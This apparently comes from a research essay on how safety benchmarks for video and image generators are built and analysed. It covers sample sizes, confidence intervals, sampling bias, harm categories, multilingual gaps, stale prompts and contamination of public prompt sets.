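The *T2VSafetyBench* results come from 689 of its 5,151 prompts. Miao and colleagues don't give the number in each category, but it can be inferred from the percentages. The copyright figures include 9.5%, 14.3%, 38.1% and 95.2%, which match 2, 3, 8 and 20 out of 21 prompts. The same reasoning suggests 85 prompts for pornography, 27 for public figures and 35 for harmful transformations.

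These sizes are inferred and not quite right, since they add up to 699 across the 14 categories, ten more than the stated total. Open-Sora-Plan's percentages also don't fit them. Its pornography figures match 66 prompts better than 85, so its results may cover fewer videos than the other models' results.

For a small sample, a standard 95% interval is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

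Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of prompts and $z$ is 1.96. GPT-4o judged 3 of Pika's 21 copyright videos harmful, an observed rate of 14.3% with an interval from about 5% to 35%. Gen3's observed rate for pornography was zero out of 85, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

The averages hide these differences because they give every category the same weight, so the 21 copyright prompts count as much as the 85 pornography prompts. Averaged this way, human judgements give Vidu a lower unsafe rate than Gen3, at 35.2% against 37.9%. Weighting by the inferred number of prompts reverses the order, with Gen3 at about 32.6% and Vidu at 33.3%. This last difference comes to five videos, which is too few to conclude that either model is safer.

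Company results need the same check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the system showed an unsafe image for 0.00% of its extremism test prompts. The other percentages in that category are consistent with a sample of 39 prompts or a multiple of 39. If there were 39, the true rate could be as high as 9%. OpenAI tests whether differences between its models could be due to chance, using only the prompts on which two models gave different results. None of the differences in the share of unsafe images shown was statistically significant.

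*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience samples.

Convenience sampling is a more serious problem than sample size. A margin of error describes the uncertainty from drawing prompts at random from a larger population. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining that population first, by stating which attack goals it includes and how often each occurs. One such population would be "harmful requests sent to Pika in January 2024". The 500 4chan sentences that an old image model could draw best are not a random sample of any population of user requests. An interval around their unsafe rate therefore accounts for random variation but not for bias from how the sentences were chosen.

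### Whether these sets exaggerate the risk

Researchers who look for prompts likely to cause harm will find harm. In the 2023 image tests, ordinary captions led to unsafe images 0.5% of the time, while Lexica prompts did so 27.7% of the time. Presenting the second figure as a typical user's chance of seeing something harmful would overstate that chance by a factor of more than 50.

Qu and colleagues can reasonably reply that they meant to measure what happens when someone deliberately misuses a model. Developers need to know this however rare such people are, because one person can make thousands of images. OpenAI interprets its own results similarly. Its challenging prompts led to an unsafe image 1.09% of the time, and it warns that the prompt set does not show how often such prompts occur in real use.

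Community text is an imperfect measure of deliberate misuse, even if testing with harmful prompts is defensible, as the reply argues. The 30 template prompts produced unsafe images almost twice as often as the Lexica prompts and three times as often as the 4chan prompts. Someone who wanted a harmful image and asked for it directly would have got one more often than either community set suggests. The unsafe rate from such a set may therefore understate how often a determined user would succeed, although it overstates the rate in ordinary use.

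The number of attempts matters too. Most of these video tests make one video per prompt, while a person who dislikes the result can try again. If a prompt has probability $p$ of producing a harmful video each time, the chance of at least one in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Testing each prompt once can give the same unsafe rate for two models that behave very differently under repeated attempts. Suppose both models have a rate of 20%, but in the first a fifth of the prompts always produce a harmful video and the rest never do, while in the second every prompt has a 20% chance of producing one on each attempt. After ten attempts per prompt, the first model will still have produced harmful videos for only 20% of the prompts, compared with 89% for the second.

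Chouldechova and colleagues studied this effect in a language model, Llama 2 7B. An earlier study had reported that 31% of 160 harmful prompts succeeded on the first attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts 50 times each, at a setting that made the answers more varied, 83% succeeded at least once. The judges and settings differed, so repetition may not account for the whole increase. Researchers testing for deliberate misuse should generate several videos per prompt and report the success rates for one attempt and for several.

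The objection is strongest where the prompts or categories include things that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political" prompts from that earlier study and judged that complying would clearly violate the company policy they were meant to test in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly acceptable in two. One sample copyright prompt in *T2VSafetyBench* is for a video of a woman running in a well-known brand of shoes. If the logo appears, the video counts towards the same average as one showing a murder. Such a rate does exaggerate risk, and calling it a measure of deliberate misuse doesn't answer the objection.

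### Estimating harm in ordinary use

To estimate how often ordinary use produces harm, a team would need a random sample of all requests to a service over a stated period. The sample would have to include blocked requests and repeat attempts, which public collections such as VidProM leave out. The team would then run the requests through the complete service and have people check the results.

Because harm is rare, a simple random sample would have to be very large. If the true rate is 0.5%, estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 videos. Sampling suspicious requests more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling saves much of this work.

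Suppose a service receives a million requests in a month, and a text classifier flags 10,000 of them. The team checks 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged requests. It finds 300 harmful videos in the first group and four in the second. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

$$0.01 \times 30\% + 0.99 \times 0.4\% \approx 0.7\%$$

More than half of the harmful videos in this example come from requests that looked harmless, because such requests are so common. Those four videos also account for most of the uncertainty in the overall rate, which has a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.3%. Checking more unflagged requests would narrow that interval most. A set built only from adversarial prompts contains no information about these requests.

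Normally, only the company running the service has the data to estimate how often typical use produces unsafe output. For its language models, OpenAI already evaluates challenging and representative prompts separately, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section for each.

Outsiders might be able to use public logs to estimate roughly how often a model misbehaves in real use. OpenAI tested this with WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and its estimates for three GPT-5 models were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, but not to rank two similar models. Nobody has shown that a public log of video requests can do as well, and VidProM lacks blocked requests, which would probably make its predictions worse.

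Even a good estimate would count harmful videos rather than measure the harm they do. A gory clip that its maker deletes and a fake news report that reaches a million people each add one to the total. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that scores fail to track real harm unless calibrated against what happens outside the test. For a video service, that would mean comparing the unsafe rate in each category with user reports, removals and the number of viewers.

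## Which harms, users and periods the sets cover

Most of the harmful prompts that researchers have taken from public communities ask for sexual or violent content. In SafeSora, which mixes users' prompts with researchers' own, Dai and colleagues labeled 61% of the potentially harmful prompts as sexual and 28% as violent.

| Label in SafeSora | Share of harmful prompts | Share of harmful videos |
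|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| Violence, injury, gore | 28.0% | 16.9% |
| Child abuse | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| Insults and hate | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Crime | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Racial discrimination | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Drugs and weapons | 1.8% | 10.4% |

The table leaves out four labels, including "other harmful content". Labels overlap, so the full columns add up to about 156% and 114%.

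A random 100 of these prompts would include about 61 sexual requests and two about drugs or weapons, so the average unsafe rate would mainly show how a model handles nudity. The shares don't measure what users want, because researchers made more than half of the prompts, partly to balance the categories. The prompts from users may be even more lopsided.

Drugs and weapons are the exception and make up a far larger share of the videos than of the prompts. The annotation guide includes guns, ammunition, drugs and sex toys in this category, and any of these can appear in a violent or sexual video whose prompt didn't mention them. For the harms that were rarer in the videos, Dai and colleagues suggest that the models failed to depict some of them and that annotators may have stopped after choosing the most fitting label.

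In the study by Pang and colleagues, only 39 of the 937 unsafe videos had the political label. Raters could also choose "Other" and suggest a new category, but no suggestion had enough support. This is weak evidence that the five categories were complete, because raters saw only clips made from old 4chan and Lexica prompts.

Choosing the categories first spreads the prompts more evenly across them. In the part of *T2VSafetyBench* that Miao and colleagues ran on nine models, pornography, the largest category, has about 12% of the prompts and misinformation has about 5%, judging by the percentages they report.

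### Harms that look ordinary on screen

Fraud and deception hardly appear in community sets. SafeSora has no label for them. Dai and colleagues took its labels partly from film ratings, which classify what a film shows and so don't need a category for deception.

Fortune (2025) describes fake doorbell-camera footage, such as an alligator approaching a child, as a popular kind of video made with OpenAI's Sora. A request for such a clip mentions a porch, a camera and an animal. None of these words would be on a list of harmful keywords, and a toxicity classifier would not flag the request.

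The same clip can be a joke between friends or evidence for a false insurance claim. Whether it deceives anyone depends on who posts it and what they say about it, and the prompt contains neither. Searching for the word "fake" won't reliably find deceptive prompts, because someone who wants to deceive has no reason to type it. A researcher could search for genres instead, such as security footage or news bulletins, but would mostly collect prompts written for harmless fun.

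Some discrimination is equally hard to find by searching text. One example in *T2VSafetyBench* is offensive only to a viewer who knows a religious dietary rule. SafeSora's annotation guide gives an example of racial discrimination in which the prompt simply asks for a neighbourhood where Black people live and the model generates a run-down one.

Companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI banned scams and fraud on Sora 2 but warned that classifiers cannot easily detect some deceptive content because it depends on context. Its published filter results cover sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, but not fraud.

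A team that wants to test for fraud can start from documented cases. It would take a fake that fact-checkers have exposed, write its own prompt for a similar scene and ask viewers whether they would believe the generated video.

### Three kinds of temporal risk

Miao and colleagues divide temporal risk into three categories. In sequential action, each frame is harmless alone but the movement is harmful, as with an obscene gesture that is recognizable only in motion. In dynamic variation, the harm comes from one thing turning into another, as when a person from some ethnic group becomes an animal. In coherent contextual risk, the harm comes from linking things shown at different times, such as subtitles that together form a hateful message.

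The order of a clip's frames affects whether viewers would block it. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people would have blocked 70.6% of clips that had passed a frame-by-frame check, but only 16.0% of the same clips with the frames shuffled.

The three categories contain about 55, 35 and 72 prompts, nearly a quarter of those that Miao and colleagues tested. Few of these prompts are likely to have come from forums or image galleries, because text chosen or written for a single picture seldom describes both the before and the after of a change.

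VidProM's users did describe movement, but selecting their prompts by toxicity score can still miss harm that unfolds over time, because someone can describe every step of such a scene in polite words. *T2VSafetyBench* selected its VidProM prompts this way. *TrajShield* (2026) makes a similar distinction for safety filters. Keyword lists and classifiers suit harm that is visible in the prompt but are much less suited to harm that unfolds over time. A more promising method would be to search VidProM for words that mark a change or a sequence, then have people read the results.

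### Sound, starting pictures and real faces

Current models accept and produce much more than the older sets can test. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes a model that generates video and sound together from a text prompt. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes one that also takes images, sound and video as input. The prompts in I2P, SafeSora and *T2VSafetyBench* are text only.

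A video's speech can be harmful even when its images are not. Miao and colleagues mention a fake video in which Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, makes crude remarks. With the sound off, such a video may show only a man talking. OpenAI scanned transcripts of Sora 2's audio, but a transcript doesn't record whose voice the words seem to be in. Gemini Omni Flash can change what a person says in an existing video. Google DeepMind restricted this ability at launch while it studied how to offer it safely. A text-only prompt set could not test it, because the test requires a video to edit.

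Jiang and colleagues cover far more kinds of input. Their 11,024 requests include every combination of two or more of text, picture, sound and video, and in 1,450 of them each input is harmless on its own. But only 725 of the requests are temporal, and fraud is not among the five harm categories.

Misuse of real people's likenesses is the clearest example of misuse that can't be identified from text alone. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) collected two million public conversations with xAI's Grok on X in February and March 2026. It analysed about 50,000 in which Grok made an image, and estimated that about 3% of these sexualised a real person without consent.

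Users often asked for small edits to an existing picture, such as different clothes or another pose. Some of these requests would look harmless without the picture and the rest of the thread. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, whom most models could not depict from a name in a text prompt. The study covers only images, so the share of private individuals could be quite different for video.

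### The habits of each site's users

The choice of site can determine what a prompt set contains. In the AI Forensics audit of image-editing tools on Hugging Face, about 61% of requests were to sexualise a person, some twenty times the Grok figure. Part of the gap arises because the audit counted requests, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those that Grok fulfilled, and because Grok's users were posting in public. But people presumably also used Hugging Face and Grok for different things.

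Sets built from commercial generation channels miss an important group of users, those who run open models at home. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that sexual AI video online comes disproportionately from a few open models, including Wan 2.x and HunyuanVideo, and that people get variants of them largely from a few sites such as Civitai. These users have no channel moderator and leave no public log, so prompts collected from Pika's Discord channels in 2023 can't show what they type.

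Adding the older sources doesn't help much, because the first Stable Diffusion enthusiasts and people arguing about politics on 4chan are probably unlike most people who now use a video app on a phone.

### Languages other than English

These sets contain so much English largely because of how researchers selected the text. For example, Qu and colleagues matched 4chan posts against English captions, so a post in Spanish had little chance of being selected. The easiest fix is to translate the prompts, but a model can then look safe simply because it doesn't understand them.

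Leng and colleagues saw this happen when they translated 30 long template prompts into Chinese and ran them on seven image models. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced no unsafe images from the Chinese prompts, compared with 28% and 20% from the English originals. Their images were damaged or unrelated to the request. VILA-U, a multimodal language model that could follow Chinese, produced unsafe images 24% of the time.

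Models that answer in text show the same pattern. *MSTS* (2025) is a safety test that pairs pictures with questions, which its developers translated by hand into ten languages. One model, MiniCPM-2.6, gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time in English and 7.5% on average in the other languages. But 47.8% of its non-English answers, compared with 5.0% in English, were safe only by accident, for example because the model misunderstood the question. Excluding these accidental cases widens the gap in unsafe answers to about 3% in English and 14% in the other languages.

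*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that the model PALO had unsafe rates as low as 4% in Urdu and 6% in Bengali, but several times higher in widely used languages such as English and Spanish. It attributes the low rates to failure rather than safety.

Harmless control prompts can also reveal this kind of failure, but only if they are in the same language as the harmful ones. A commercial service may behave differently from the video model alone, because a language model may rewrite the prompt before generation.

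Translation also keeps the original writer's idea of what is offensive, which may leave out slurs, gestures or massacres that everyone in another country would recognise. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations with versions adapted to local culture and found that, inside the language models it studied, both were only weakly connected to the patterns that safety training had produced for English. This evidence is correlational and comes from text models, but it is a reason to collect prompts from local communities as well as translating old ones.

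Culture also influences how people judge the videos. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it may have biased their reviewers, and Pang and colleagues used only raters who lived in the United States. American raters could miss much of the harm that a Korean or Nigerian prompt set was meant to find.

### What users think of and what language models think of

Language models can write prompts for categories that have few examples in community text. Potter and colleagues cover 13 kinds of risk in their video test, including flashing images that might trigger epilepsy, which few people would request in a public channel. But someone has to think of a category before a model can write prompts for it, while users' prompts sometimes include harms that nobody had listed.

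There is little measured evidence on whether user-written or model-written prompts cover more. Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4 repeated itself even when they asked for variety, but they don't report how often. Comparing category counts doesn't answer the question, because researchers decide how many prompts a language model writes for each category. No published study seems to have counted the distinct kinds of harmful request in equal samples of user-written and model-written video prompts.

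### Estimating what a sample has missed

The Good–Turing estimate, a method from statistics, uses the rare items in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed:

$$\text{share of requests of unseen kinds} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts in the sample, and $f_1$ is the number of kinds of request that appear exactly once.

This works because we can treat each prompt in turn as if it were the next one drawn, and check whether the others include any of its kind. They include none for $f_1$ of the $n$ prompts, those whose kind appeared only once, so $f_1/n$ is a good guide to how often the next new prompt would be of a kind not yet in the sample.

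Suppose a team draws 1,000 harmful prompts at random from a channel and sorts them into 240 kinds, such as "fake arrest of a politician". If 90 kinds appear only once, then an estimated 9% (90/1,000) of harmful requests in the channel are of kinds missing from the sample. If another 40 kinds appear exactly twice, the 95% interval for this estimate is roughly 6.5% to 11.5%.

The result is a share of requests, so it doesn't measure how many kinds are missing or how bad they are. It also depends on how finely the team divides the kinds, so to compare two sources, the same people must sort both samples by the same rules.

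The method assumes that every harmful prompt in the channel had the same chance of entering the sample, independently of the others. Most existing sets violate this assumption. A Lexica search returned the pictures closest to chosen terms, and a toxicity threshold selects the sentences rated most toxic. Removing near-duplicates is worse, because it destroys the repetition that the method depends on. If the team had kept one prompt of each kind, all 240 would appear once and the estimate would be 100%.

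People who revise one request thirty times are also a problem because their prompts are not independent. Sampling users at random and taking one random prompt from each largely solves this, but the estimate then describes a typical user's requests and gives heavy users less weight.

Even a proper random sample covers only the source it came from. If 20 kinds of prompt appeared exactly once among 1,000 prompts from GPT-4, the estimated chance of the next prompt being a new kind would be 2%. More prompts from GPT-4 under the same instructions would then add little, although users might be asking for many things that GPT-4 never produces. Similarly, no calculation on VidProM can account for requests that Pika blocked and left out of its public channels.

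### Old prompts and new models

The main community sources date from before today's video models.

| Source | When people wrote the text | What they expected back | Largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan set | 2016–2017 | Replies from other users | Requests to a generator |
| Lexica and I2P | 2022 | A still picture | Movement and sound |
| VidProM | 2023–2024 | A three-second video | Speech, longer scenes, starting pictures |

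The people and events in the prompts also become outdated. A set from 2016 and 2017 can't contain a request for a false scene from a later war or election.

Researchers keep using these prompts. In 2025, Ma and colleagues added pictures to prompts from *T2VSafetyBench*. In March 2026, Leng and colleagues compared image models on 1,184 prompts, most of them from 4chan, Lexica and I2P. Jiang and colleagues also started from existing sets, including I2P, SafeSora and *T2VSafetyBench*, when they wrote the openly harmful requests for their 2026 test of sound and video. Since *T2VSafetyBench* draws on VidProM, a prompt typed to Pika in 2023 may have influenced that test.

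Researchers reuse prompts because they are free, others have already checked them, and a fixed set makes it possible to compare models from different years. But the comparison can mislead when models become more capable. In Leng and colleagues' sample, an automatic classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. A newer model that draws the same prompts properly will seem less safe, even if its developer has weakened no safeguard. Old prompts can therefore yield more output labelled unsafe over time, even as they cover less and less of what people do.

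The prompts can also test a way of generating content that a service has already blocked. In September 2025, OpenAI did not let Sora 2 users generate public figures from text, and it restricted uploads of photographs showing people. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload pictures of family and friends after confirming that they had consent. The product was no longer available the next month. A list of celebrity names would have tested the rule on public figures but not the rule on uploads.

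Tests also lag behind the models. *SafeGen-Bench*, published by Ma and colleagues in 2026, reports results for Gen-3 Turbo and the first version of Kling, both from 2024. Its hate category uses prompts for open, offensive gestures and avoids subtle glances or expressions because the models of the time couldn't convey them, so a better model needs harder prompts in that category.

### When developers have seen the prompts

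Anyone can train a filter on a public prompt set. Dai and colleagues encouraged this with SafeSora, which they used to train a moderation model and fine-tune a video model. This is a sensible use of the data, but it makes the prompts unreliable as a test. A filter trained on the prompts will block them, and perhaps close variants, but still pass the same requests in new words, so the unsafe rate on the set falls more than the risk does.

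Training the video model on these prompts can raise or lower its measured safety. If a developer pairs harmful prompts with harmless videos during safety training, the model will look safer on those prompts than on others. But if VidProM's harmful prompts enter ordinary training along with the videos Pika made from them, the model may get better at producing such videos.

Prompts in a company's private tests can also overlap with those used to tune its filters. OpenAI tuned Sora 2's prompt filters and blocklists using findings from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and it also took its evaluation prompts from red-teaming. OpenAI doesn't say whether any prompts were used for both. If some were, the reported success rates of 95% to 99.7% at blocking unsafe content are probably higher than they would be for new prompts.

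### Refreshing a set and keeping part of it private

A team can measure the effect of publication by dividing its prompts at random before releasing any, then publishing one half and keeping the other private. For example, it could put 500 prompts in each half and test the same service on both halves before publication and a year later.

| Unsafe rate | Before publication | A year later |
|---|---|---|
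| Published half | 30% | 18% |
| Private half | 30% | 27% |

After a year, harmful results have fallen by 12 percentage points on the published half of the prompts and by 3 points on the private half, where the fall could be chance. Because the split was random, the 9-point gap (95% interval roughly 4 to 14 points) most likely comes from publication. Comparing old public prompts with newly written ones would be less convincing, since the new prompts might be harder.

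Testing a commercial service reveals the private prompts to the company, which may log them and use them to improve its filter. The team could ask for an agreement that forbids this. Otherwise it should divide the private half into batches, use each batch for one round of testing, and then publish it so that others can check the result.

To refresh the set, the team collects prompts again at fixed intervals, say every six months, from the same sources and by the same rules. It keeps the old prompts, dates each new group and reports the groups separately. It should run old and new prompts on the same model in the same week. If it tests last year's model with last year's prompts and this year's model with new ones, it can't tell whether a change in the results comes from the model or the prompts. Open models make this easier, because the team can store last year's version and run it again.

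Some sources will disappear or lose their users, and a team that kept to its old list would then sample the wrong population. A team that adds a new site should collect from both the old and new sites for at least one round. Otherwise, a sudden rise in requests involving real people's photographs, for instance, might only reflect the move from a chat channel to a forum.
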